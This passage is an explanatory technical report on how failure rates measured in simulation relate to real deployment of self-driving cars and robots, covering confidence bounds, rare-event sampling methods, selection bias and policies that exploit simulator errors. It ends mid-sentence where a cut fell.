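# What failure rates measured in simulation tell us about real deployment

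## What a simulated failure rate measures and how it can differ from the real one

Simulation-based testing runs the software that controls a vehicle or robot inside a computer model of the world and records how it behaves. Developers of self-driving cars, delivery robots and robot arms rely on it because real tests are slow and can put people at risk when the situation is dangerous. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road driving to show with statistical confidence that a system matches human fatality rates. A simulator can run rare and hazardous situations in parallel, as often as the developer likes. The result is usually a single number, the share of tests that the software failed. That number describes performance in the simulated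 world, and further evidence is needed to draw conclusions about real streets.

### Policies, failures and conditions of use

The software under test is the policy, the program (usually a learned one) that chooses what the vehicle or robot does. The simulator stands in for everything else. It computes what the sensors would register, receives the policy's action, works out how the scene changes and computes the next sensor readings. Engineers call this closed-loop because each action affects what the policy sees afterwards. Checking a policy's choices against a fixed log takes less work, but small errors can't build on each other there. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robotics, cites a comparison of six robot policies in which the error on logged actions had an average correlation of only 0.308 with real success.

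A failure rate depends on how failure is defined. In driving, a failure may be a crash, a near-miss or a human taking over the controls. In robotics the definitions vary more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands. One paper in the survey counts a grasp as successful if the object stays 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. Only 70 of the 113 papers state how many trials a reported rate is based on. Gao and colleagues also point out that 90% success with retries is a weaker result than 90% at the first attempt.

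The conditions of use also need defining. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which its designers intend it to work. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, connect it with nominal conditions, meaning sound brakes, clear road markings, no temporary roadworks, and other road users who obey the rules. The domain may include rain without specifying whether it falls on one day in ten or one in three. The deployment distribution adds how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. Tests confined to nominal conditions also leave out the roadworks and people crossing on red that occur on real streets.

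The simulated failure rate is the probability that the policy fails on a test drawn from the simulator's distribution of tests, while the real failure rate is the probability that the same policy fails on a task that comes up in actual use.

### Kinds of simulator

Four kinds are in common use, and many test set-ups combine them:

- A physics engine computes motion, contact and sensor signals from equations and a modelled 3D scene.
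- Replay feeds the policy recordings of real drives, in which the other traffic cannot react to what the policy does.
- Neural reconstruction turns footage of a real place into a scene that can be viewed from new positions, though the results suffer away from the recorded route.
- A learned video model or world model generates the next camera images from earlier ones and from the policy's actions.

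Learned world models are the newest kind of simulator. The system in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) learned from about 21,000 hours of driving and can generate scenes that no one recorded at a given location, such as a storm or a car with a mattress on its roof. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several groups that train or rank policies inside such models, including Google's Gemini Robotics team, which used the Veo video model as the simulator.

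The accuracy of a simulated failure rate depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the real behaviour that matters for the test. More realistic images do not guarantee a more accurate rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that better images can leave a vehicle's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error near a braking threshold can reverse a test's result.

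### A worked example: the delivery robot

The following invented example recurs throughout. A company has built a delivery robot that travels on pavements and crosses side streets. Its policy determines when it leaves the kerb, how fast it goes and when it turns back. A crossing counts as a failure if the robot touches a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or forces one of them to brake hard or swerve. The company runs the same version of the policy on a million simulated crossings and 500 real ones.

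| | Crossings | Failures | Estimated rate | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | about 0.00012 |
| Real streets | 500 | 0 | 0 | about 0.006 |

The last column gives an upper confidence bound because the estimated real rate of zero is plainly too optimistic. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) similarly cautioned surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths that a complication that has not yet happened may still happen. The method for computing the bound gives a value at or above the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below 0.006.

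For a series without failures the calculation is short. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Gao and colleagues give the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.00597 for 500 crossings, compared with 0.006 from the rule of three. If the real rate were higher than 0.00597, 500 crossings would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

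When there are failures, the same reasoning applies, but the bound depends on how many there were. *CORE-RL* (2026), on the reliability of learned policies, uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. For 100 failures in a million crossings, it is about 0.00012. *CORE-RL* sets the confidence level separately from the acceptable failure rate, and certifies a policy only if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. Suppose the company will tolerate one failure in a thousand crossings. Its simulated bound is less than an eighth of that rate, but its real bound is six times that rate.

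Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about. Five hundred crossings of one quiet corner on a dry afternoon would not meet these assumptions.

The upper bound on the simulated failure rate is 0.00012, and the upper bound on the real one is 0.006, fifty times higher. Both bounds are correct, but there are too few real crossings to show how close the two rates are. If the real rate were 0.002, twenty times the simulated estimate, the robot would still have about a 37% chance of completing 500 crossings without a failure. The company's clean record on the street is therefore consistent with a simulator that is exactly right, and fairly consistent with one that underestimates the failure rate by a factor of twenty.

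### Splitting the error

Why can the company not close the gap by running more simulations? Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, answer this by splitting the difference between a real estimate and a simulated one into three terms. In the notation used here, p_sim and p_real are the true simulated and real failure rates, and a hat marks an estimate from a finite number of tests:

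p̂_real − p̂_sim = (p_sim − p̂_sim) + (p_real − p_sim) + (p̂_real − p_real)

The term p_sim − p̂_sim is the simulated sampling error, which arises because the company ran a million simulated crossings rather than infinitely many. The term p̂_real − p_real is the real sampling error, which arises in the same way from the 500 street crossings. The middle term, p_real − p_sim, is the discrepancy. Zhao and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their "bias" is the discrepancy with its sign reversed.

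Running more simulations reduces only the simulated sampling error. In the example, that error is typically 0.00001, a tenth of the estimated rate. A hundred million crossings would cut it to 0.000001, but the real bound would stay at 0.006 and the discrepancy would not change. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that tests sharing a modelling error do not count as independent evidence about reality. If the simulator's tyres grip wet asphalt too well, they do so in all of the million runs.

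The same problem arises when failures are common enough to count. Zhao and colleagues introduce a test of simulator fidelity with an example that has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (a rate of 0.034) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (0.0225). The standard error, a measure of the typical sampling error, is about 0.0081 for the road rate, 0.0033 for the simulated rate, and 0.0088 for the difference between them. The observed difference of 0.0115 is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be a real discrepancy or chance. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000 would lower the standard error of the difference only to about 0.0084, and unlimited simulation would lower it only to 0.0081, because the uncertainty from the 500 road tests would remain.

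Only a change to the simulator, or to the tests it draws, reduces the discrepancy itself. It has two sources, which are easiest to see if one sorts crossings into kinds. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where w is how often each kind occurs and p, with the same subscript, is how often the policy fails in it. Suppose a parked van blocks the robot's view in 1% of simulated crossings, that the robot fails in 0.5% of those, and that it fails in 0.005% of the rest. The sum is 0.0001, as in the table. Now suppose vans block the view in 4% of crossings on the company's real streets. The real rate is then about 0.00025, two and a half times the simulated one, even though the simulator predicts the outcome of each crossing perfectly. If drivers coming past a real van also brake later than the simulated drivers do, and the robot fails there in 1% of cases, the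 real rate rises to about 0.00045. Wrong frequencies and wrong outcomes multiply each other.

The discrepancy can also be negative. A simulator may produce both false alarms, where the robot fails in simulation but not in reality, and false safes, where it passes in simulation but fails in reality. The two can cancel in the overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that simulated and real estimates may agree closely while the tests behind them detect very different failures, so a discrepancy of zero does not show that the robot fails the same tests in simulation as in reality.

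### Four claims and what each one needs

How much of this matters depends on what the company wants to claim. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that finding failures, comparing versions, deciding whether a system passes and estimating operational risk require different evidence. Four claims are common, and they are listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

The easiest claim to support with a simulation is that a failure is possible. One simulated collision is enough to suggest this, without a failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes searching for a failure, known as falsification, from estimating the probability of one. For falsification, the simulator has to be right about only one situation, which engineers can often check on a closed track. The main danger is an unfair test. Li and colleagues describe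 scenarios in which another car cuts in so abruptly that no vehicle with ordinary brakes could avoid it, and a failure there reveals little about the policy. A search that finds no failures does not show that failure is impossible.

To claim that policy A is better than policy B, the company needs the simulator to rank them correctly, which it can do even when both rates are far off. If A fails at 0.0001 in simulation and 0.001 in reality, and B at 0.0002 and 0.002, the simulator understates both rates tenfold but still ranks A ahead of B. Some evidence suggests that simulators can do this. Gao and colleagues report that success rates in SIMPLER, a simulator built to look like the real robot's workplace, had a correlation of 0.924 with real ones across six policies, though they limit that agreement to the policies, tasks and changes tested. Checking a ranking on real hardware takes many trials.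 They calculate that it takes about 356 per policy to tell a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7, and delivery robots fail far less often than that.

It is harder still to show that a change reduced risk. Two versions of a policy usually produce different outcomes in only a few situations, and the size of the improvement depends on how often those situations arise on the street. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of those faults without making its users any safer in practice. Zhao and colleagues also model how testing and repair affect the failure rate. If a single fault causes failures at rate q, and each test exposes it with probability d, then the expected failure rate after t tests, with the fault repaired if found, is q(1 − d)ᵗ. The model optimistically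 assumes that a repair removes the fault completely and adds no new one. Even so, if the simulator cannot reproduce the fault, d is zero and the rate remains q after any number of tests.

The hardest claim to support is that the real failure rate lies below a stated number. A correct ranking doesn't help, nor does a shared error that cancels between two versions. The company needs tests that match the deployment distribution, or a way to reweight them, and a limit on the absolute discrepancy between the simulated and real rates. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes the typical approach as measuring how far the simulator's distribution departs from the real one and correcting the simulated bound by that amount. For the delivery robot, a simulated bound of 0.00012 and a target of 0.001 allow a discrepancy of up to 0.00088. The company can't establish that the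 discrepancy is that small from 500 real crossings, which rule out only real rates above 0.006. Without the simulator, it would need about 3,000 real crossings with no failure to support a rate below 0.001, and about 25,000 to match the simulator's 0.00012.

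## Estimating a rare failure rate inside the simulator

Engineers can reduce the sampling error in an estimate of the simulated failure rate by running more tests or choosing them better. The methods below all estimate this rate but differ in how they choose tests.

### Plain random sampling

The simplest method draws n tests from the simulator's own distribution and counts the failures:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ),

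where xᵢ is the i-th test and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the policy fails it and 0 if it passes. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). An error of 0.0001 is small if the rate is 0.1 and useless if the rate is 0.0001, so for rare failures engineers divide the standard error by the rate, which gives the relative standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Setting this to 0.1 gives np = 100, so n = 100/p. At p = 0.0001 that is 1,000,000 runs, the number the company used in the invented delivery-robot example. Since np is the expected number of failures, this means testing until about 100 failures have occurred. A policy with one-tenth the failure rate needs ten times as many runs.

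Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash probability of an average US driver at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. Measuring the crash rate of an equally safe driving policy to within 10% would take about 53 million simulated miles, and each new version of the software would need the same number again.

### Importance sampling

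Nearly all of those miles are uneventful. Importance sampling draws the tests from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous situations are common, and then gives each failure a weight that undoes the change:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with xᵢ drawn from q.

Here P(x) is the probability of test x under the simulator's natural distribution. If q produces a test 40 times as often as P does, each failure on that test counts as 1/40 of a failure.

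In the delivery-robot example, half of the simulated failures happened when a parked van blocked the robot's view. Suppose the other half happen when a car turns into the side street without signalling. The company runs 20,000 crossings and devotes most of them to these two situations:

| Situation | Natural frequency | Share of test runs | Weight | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
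| Van blocks the view | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 8,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Car turns without signalling | 0.5% | 40% | 0.0125 | 8,000 | 80 | 1 |
| All other crossings | 98.5% | 20% | 4.925 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted failures add up to 2, and 2/20,000 is 0.0001, the same rate as before. The relative standard error is about 9.7%, so 20,000 runs give about the same precision as a million runs with plain sampling.

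The risk is in the last row. Suppose ordinary crossings do fail, once in 20,000 runs. The true simulated rate is then about 0.00015, but 4,000 ordinary runs have an 82% chance of containing no failures. The company would then report 0.0001 with an apparent error of 10%, and its data would not reveal the mistake.

The problem is worse if q leaves out a situation completely. Feng and colleagues state that the average is correct only if q is above zero wherever a failure is possible. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested an emergency braking and steering system in deliberately aggressive highway traffic, then reweighted the crashes to natural frequencies. Their simulated drivers all aim for a gap of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds behind the car ahead. Crashes among drivers who prefer longer gaps can't appear in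 this sample, so reweighting can't add them to the estimate.

### Subset simulation

Importance sampling requires the company to know in advance where the failures are. Subset simulation, which comes from the analysis of structural failures, works towards them in stages. It needs a score S that rises as a crossing gets closer to failure. For the robot this could be the hardest braking it forces on anyone, with contact scored higher than any braking. Given rising levels b₁ to b₄, where b₄ marks failure, the rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

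p = P(S ≥ b₁) · P(S ≥ b₂ | S ≥ b₁) · P(S ≥ b₃ | S ≥ b₂) · P(S ≥ b₄ | S ≥ b₃).

If each factor is 0.1, the product is 0.0001, and a probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate.

The company first runs 2,000 ordinary crossings and sets b₁ at the score that the worst 200 reached. It then makes small random changes to those 200, such as a car arriving slightly earlier, and keeps a changed crossing only if it still scores at least b₁. An acceptance rule ensures that crossings occur in the same proportions as under the simulator's natural distribution. Once there are 2,000 crossings at or above b₁, the company sets b₂ in the same way and repeats the process. Four levels take about 7,400 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative standard error would be about 13%. It is larger in practice because many runs descend from the same few starting points.

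A poor score can mislead the search. If a software fault sometimes makes the robot freeze in the road with no near-miss beforehand, the early levels will mostly discard the crossings that lead to these freezes.

### A natural traffic model and an adversarial one

A real drive is much harder to reweight than the table above, because it contains thousands of random choices by other drivers. Feng, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan worked on this problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). They took recordings from instrumented cars in Michigan and kept only highway driving between 20 and 40 metres per second, on dry roads in daylight, which left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. They sorted the data into six situations, such as free driving, following another car and cutting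 in. For each combination of speeds and gaps, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration.

In the simulation, every background car draws its next manoeuvre from these counts once per second. The group calls the result a naturalistic driving environment. Over about 20,000 simulated kilometres, the simulated speeds and gaps were distributed much like the recorded ones. Two standard models of driver behaviour gave visibly unnatural distributions. A rate measured in this traffic describes dry highways in daylight, since the model contains no rain or darkness.

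To make the traffic adversarial, the researchers can't simply make every driver aggressive. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all the altered choices, and the efficiency of importance sampling falls exponentially as the number of altered choices grows. They therefore alter very few. About 91.5% of fatal injuries in US crashes in 2018 came from crashes that involved only one or two vehicles, so one background car at a few moments is usually enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out the calculation for each time step:

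1. For every background car and every manoeuvre open to it, multiply the natural probability of the manoeuvre by the chance that it leads to a crash with the vehicle under test. That chance comes from a surrogate, a stand-in model of the tested vehicle, because the testers treat the real policy as a black box.
2. Add up these products for each car. If every total is zero, all cars drive naturally.
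3. Otherwise, take the car with the highest total and raise the probability of its dangerous manoeuvres. All other cars still drive naturally.
4. Record the ratio of the natural probability to the raised one for the manoeuvre that the car actually makes.

Suppose drivers cut in at such a moment once in 1,000 times and the adversarial car once in 10. The ratio is 0.01, and a second such cut-in during the same drive would reduce the weight to 0.0001.

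The method's weak point is the surrogate. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn that the method may underestimate the crash rate if the tested vehicle is unsafe in states where the surrogate is safe, because the adversarial traffic will rarely create those states. This is the same problem as the 82% in the delivery robot example. To address it, they combine several surrogates and adjust the mixture as results come in.

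### Dense reinforcement learning

In the 2021 version, hand-written rules determined how strongly to favour a dangerous manoeuvre. In their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a reward, to train a neural network to make that decision. The reward is highest when the crash estimate has the least variance, so the network learns to generate the traffic that lets the simulator estimate the rate most efficiently.

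Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every training drive ends without a crash, so the network receives almost no information. The researchers' solution, dense reinforcement learning, deletes every moment at which no manoeuvre by the other cars would change the risk of a crash, and joins up the critical moments that remain. In a simpler exercise, where the aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned from what was left, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress. The paper includes a proof that the deletions leave the expected training signal unchanged and reduce its variance.

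When the researchers collected training data with the network they were training, the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. If the network never makes a certain dangerous manoeuvre, its training data contain none of the crashes that manoeuvre causes. Training can even lower the network's apparent variance by steering it away from crashes that are hard to evaluate. The researchers switched to collecting data with a fixed rule that makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

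The main test used a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway and aimed for a 90% interval extending no more than 30% either side of the estimate. By the same reasoning as for 100/p, plain sampling needs about 30/p runs for this, or 190 million drives at the measured rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per drive. With the trained traffic, the test needed 91,000 drives on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The ratio ranged from about 940 to 2,300 across the other highway layouts and distances, and was about 2,370 on a model of a real German roundabout.

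These ratios compare the trained traffic with plain sampling in the same simulated traffic. They count only test runs and exclude training, which used a cluster with 500 processor cores. The raw crash rate in the trained traffic was 3.21 × 10⁻³ per drive, about 20,000 times the natural rate, but the number of test runs needed fell by a factor of only about 2,000 because the crashes have unequal weights. The 91,000 drives contain about 290 crashes, which together give the same precision as 30 equally weighted crashes.

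Feng and colleagues also report a speed-up of about 100,000 times on two test tracks, where a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual traffic. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million for plain sampling. The researchers simplified the traffic models to make the tests feasible, so the larger speed-up is partly due to traffic that is easier to test in. They call all these estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as estimates from the natural simulated traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic crashes at the same rate as real traffic.

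### The TeraSim assessment

The group's October 2026 assessment addresses this directly. Its crash-rate test runs on TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator that contains both the natural and the adversarial model. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results for Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The route includes signalised intersections, roundabouts and urban roads.

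They first compared crashes among the simulated human drivers with five years of Michigan crash records. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated drivers were tuned to produce it. Each driver has some probability of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while, which can lead to a crash (see Part I). The researchers scale the probabilities of different human errors and rerun the simulation until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. A stricter check would use crashes that played no part in the tuning, such as those in another town. Liu and colleagues also say they had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times. Even a good match for human drivers doesn't establish how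 people would behave around an automated car.

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human average. The testers bypassed its perception software and supplied the true positions of all other road users, so the figure excludes crashes caused by perception errors. The test also exposed faults, including one in which the car tried to steer around a vehicle edging into a roundabout and got stuck. The Autoware developers fixed that problem after the researchers reported it.

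Two real cars also drove on the physical track. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe drove laps among virtual traffic, again with perception bypassed, and crashed in several different ways. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 was tested with a dummy car and a dummy child, and passed all ten test cases. These were demonstrations, and the crash rate of 3.01 per thousand miles comes only from the simulated car.

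### When the modelled frequencies are wrong

All of these methods take the natural frequencies from the simulator's own model, so they share its errors, such as the one with the parked vans. If cars turn without signalling in 2.5% of the delivery robot's real crossings rather than 0.5%, those crossings contribute 0.00025 to the failure rate instead of 0.00005, and the real failure rate is 0.0003. Importance sampling still gives 0.0001. With two million runs, its 95% interval would run from about 0.000098 to 0.000102, which is narrow but centred on a third of the real rate. Plain sampling and subset simulation would converge on the same wrong number.

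If the company learns the correct frequency of unsignalled turns, it can correct the estimate without rerunning any simulations. The weight for these turns rises from 0.0125 to 0.0625, so the 80 failures count as 5 instead of 1, and the estimate becomes 6/20,000, or 0.0003. It is therefore worth storing the failures in each situation separately from the assumed frequencies.

Measuring the frequency is harder. If three cars turned without signalling during the company's 500 real crossings, the 95% interval for the frequency would run from about 0.12% to 1.7%, a fourteenfold range. A camera at the kerb could count turning cars without the robot, and by the 100/p rule about 20,000 observed crossings would be enough to estimate the 0.5% frequency to within 10%. This is far easier than observing failures, although drivers may behave differently when a robot is waiting to cross.

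Another traffic model shows how much the frequencies can vary. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports that a learned model of one real roundabout produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in police records. The roundabout's crash rate is about 65 times the Michigan average per mile. A test route with slightly too many or too few roundabouts like this would give a very different total, even with a perfect simulation of each one.

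Whether such errors matter depends on the claim. If every Autoware crash came from one kind of situation that the model made five times too common, the corrected rate would still be about 200 times the human average, and the conclusion that the system was unsafe would hold. But if a policy appeared to crash half as often as people do, and the model made the situations where it crashes five times too rare, the policy could crash two and a half times as often as people.

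In the extreme case, a situation never appears in the data, so its modelled frequency is zero. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* that tests built from recorded traffic omit any risky pattern the recordings lack. They trained surrounding cars to obstruct a lane change while respecting traffic rules, which raised the collision rates of the systems they tested. Their method is falsification, because the paper gives no weights for converting the higher collision rates back to natural ones.

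### Hard scenarios without frequencies

The same limit applies to any fixed list of difficult tests. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, and a list gives the p's but not the w's. Without the w's, the sum could be anywhere between the smallest p and the largest. For the delivery robot, a list of the two dangerous situations would give failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, which average 0.75%, or 75 times the overall simulated failure rate.

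The 2026 assessment includes a list of this kind, with 14 driving skills such as reacting to a car that cuts in or to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware.Universe passed six of them. Its collision rate ranged from zero on those six to 79% on the pedestrian skill, and the plain average over all 14 is 21%. That average depends on which skills the testers chose, so adding 14 that the car always passes would halve it. In Part I, Liu and colleagues say that this test does not estimate a crash rate. They concentrate the cases in the riskier regions and leave out trivial cases and those in which no car could avoid a collision.

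The test certifies, with a stated confidence, that the car avoids collisions across a whole scenario. The calculation assumes that a car which passes one case will also pass similar cases nearby, and the worked example assigns zero probability to a hidden failure near a passed case. Li and colleagues found reason to doubt this kind of assumption. They tested whether eight open-source driving systems that passed a hard case also passed easier ones, and whether systems that passed a manoeuvre from one state also passed it from the intermediate states along the way. Most of the systems were not consistent in these ways.

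The same problem applies to the Tesla's ten passes. The testers chose the ten cases to cover different levels of risk in two scenarios, so the passes don't give a statistical bound on the car's failure rate in real driving. Even if the cases had been drawn at random from real driving situations, the method behind the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper confidence bound at about 26%.

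## When the system was trained or chosen in the simulator that tests it

The calculations so far assume that the policy was fixed before testing began. In practice, developers usually train a policy in the simulator, compare several versions there and report the failure rate of the best one. Selecting the best version lowers the reported rate because that version has usually also had lucky tests. Training in the simulator can lower it further by finding behaviour that succeeds only because of an error in the simulator, which is known as exploitation. Fresh runs in the same simulator correct for selection but cannot reveal exploitation.

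### The best of twenty policies

Suppose a developer has 20 policies that each fail 5% of the time and tests each one 100 times. A policy fails 5 tests on average, but the counts vary, and the developer picks the policy with the fewest failures. The chance that all 20 policies fail at least k tests is the chance that one does, raised to the 20th power. Adding up this chance for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average lowest count:

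0.888 + 0.470 + 0.081 + 0.003 ≈ 1.44.

The chosen policy therefore appears to fail about 1.4% of the time, when its true rate is 5%.

This happens with any set of policies. The lowest estimate is never above the estimate for any particular policy j, so its expected value is never above pⱼ, the true rate of that policy. Since this holds for every policy, including the best one,

E[min p̂ᵢ] ≤ min pᵢ.

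The bias shrinks as the number of tests grows, so it matters most when tests are few, as they are on real hardware. With 10,000 tests per policy, the lowest measured rate would average about 4.6%. If the company in the invented delivery-robot example had run a million crossings for each of 20 versions that all fail once in 10,000 crossings, and had picked the one with the fewest failures, that version would have about 82 failures on average instead of 100.

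Selecting the winner also makes its uncorrected confidence bound less reliable. The table shows the 95% upper confidence bound the developer would report for the winner, without and then with a correction for the other 19 policies.

| Winner's failures in 100 tests | How often this happens | Bound ignoring selection | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 42% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
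| 2 | 39% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

In the first two rows, the uncorrected bound lies below the true rate of 5%. It should be wrong in at most 5% of experiments but is wrong in 53%.

The simplest fix is to test the chosen system again on fresh runs and report only those results. The fresh results were not used to choose the system, so they average 5%. This works only once, because a developer who dislikes the fresh result and switches to the runner-up is selecting again.

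The other cure keeps the original tests and demands more confidence from each bound. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove that picking the lowest of m independent bounds, each with confidence 1 − δ, can reduce the confidence to (1 − δ)ᵐ. For 20 bounds at 95%, that is 36%. The worst case arises when all the policies are equally good. To guarantee 1 − δ for the winner, each bound needs an error rate of

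1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m),

which statisticians call the Šidák correction. For 20 policies it means computing each bound at 99.74% confidence, as in the last column of the table. If all the policies face the same simulated situations, the bounds are no longer independent, and the developer should use the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, δ/m.

Vincent and colleagues show why the correction is needed using a simulated robot hand that turns an egg. They prepared 20 fixed sequences of movements and ran each 30 times, varying the egg's density and friction at random. For each sequence they computed an upper bound on the 70th percentile of the cost, which measures how far the egg ends up from its target position and orientation. They then picked the sequence with the lowest bound and repeated the whole procedure 500 times. The bounds were meant to hold in 80% of repetitions, but only the corrected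 one did.

The correction must count every candidate, including versions that the developer tried and discarded. Training compares an enormous number of slightly different policies, which makes this count nearly meaningless. Fresh tests are then the practical choice, and they are easy to run in a simulator.

### Exploiting the simulator's errors

Vincent and colleagues' main guarantees assume that the simulator exactly reproduces reality, although they also extend them to a stated amount of mismatch. Choosing the system that performs best in simulation biases the sampling error in that system's favour, while a system that exploits the simulator's flaws widens the gap between its simulated and real performance.

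Suppose the drivers in the delivery robot's simulator always slow down gently for a robot that is already in the road, and the company rewards quick crossings during training. The robot may then learn to edge out in front of approaching cars in 2% of crossings instead of waiting. This always works in simulation, so the simulated failure rate stays at 0.0001. If one real driver in 20 does not slow down in time, edging out adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the real failure rate, which becomes 0.0011. Another million simulated crossings would give about 0.0001 again, and there would still be a 58% chance of seeing no failure in the 500 real crossings.

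An earlier measurement of the discrepancy would not help either. A policy that waits at the kerb never relies on how drivers react to a robot in the road, so testing it would not have exposed the simulator's error in modelling those reactions. The discrepancy depends on the policy as well as the simulator, so training can increase it even if the simulator does not change.

### Sliding along walls

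In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an early measurement of this problem, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine learned navigation policies on a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a given point in a room and stop within 20 cm of it. They scanned the room, with its cardboard obstacles, into a simulator called Habitat. Each policy made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the simulated one, 810 runs in all. None of the policies had been trained in this room.

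Under the settings of a 2019 competition held entirely in the Habitat simulator, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, so simulated success rates were almost useless for choosing between policies.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to end, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. Policies could therefore appear to take paths shorter than the shortest possible one.

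Kadian and colleagues then switched sliding off. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success, and from 0.603 to 0.875 for a score that also rewards short paths. The number of pairs of policies that simulation ranked in the wrong order fell from nine of 36 to five.

The improved figures are somewhat optimistic, for the same reason as in the example of the 20 policies. The researchers tried both sliding settings with 11 levels of motion noise and kept the combination with the highest correlation, using the same nine policies in the same room. Even without that selection, nine policies are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The finding about sliding is still credible, because the old and new settings differ only in sliding and the physical explanation is clear.

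It is less clear how much of the inflation came from training. Only three of the nine policies trained with sliding on. In a larger set of scanned buildings, switching sliding off at test time lowered the path score of those three by 0.27 on average, and that of the other six by 0.17. The three also trained without motion noise, which may account for part of the difference. So much of the inflation was in the scores of policies that had never trained with sliding, because the simulator let them slide when they collided. In the real room, the three scored slightly better than the others on average, 0.61 against 0.55. A policy that benefits from a simulator error may still work well in reality, but its simulated score is a poor guide to its real performance.

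The error persisted after it was discovered. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that Habitat still has sliding switched on by default. Most of the published methods the paper checked switch sliding off, but one, FGPrompt, was still training and testing with it on.

### Simulation optimization bias

Finding such problems on real robots is slow and sometimes breaks the robots, so it would be useful to estimate beforehand how much the simulator overstates performance. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, attempt this for training in which the simulator's friction, masses and delays vary at random. Each combination of values is in effect a different simulator.

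Let J(θ) be the average score of a policy with parameters θ over all such simulators, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n simulators used in training. The simulation optimization bias is

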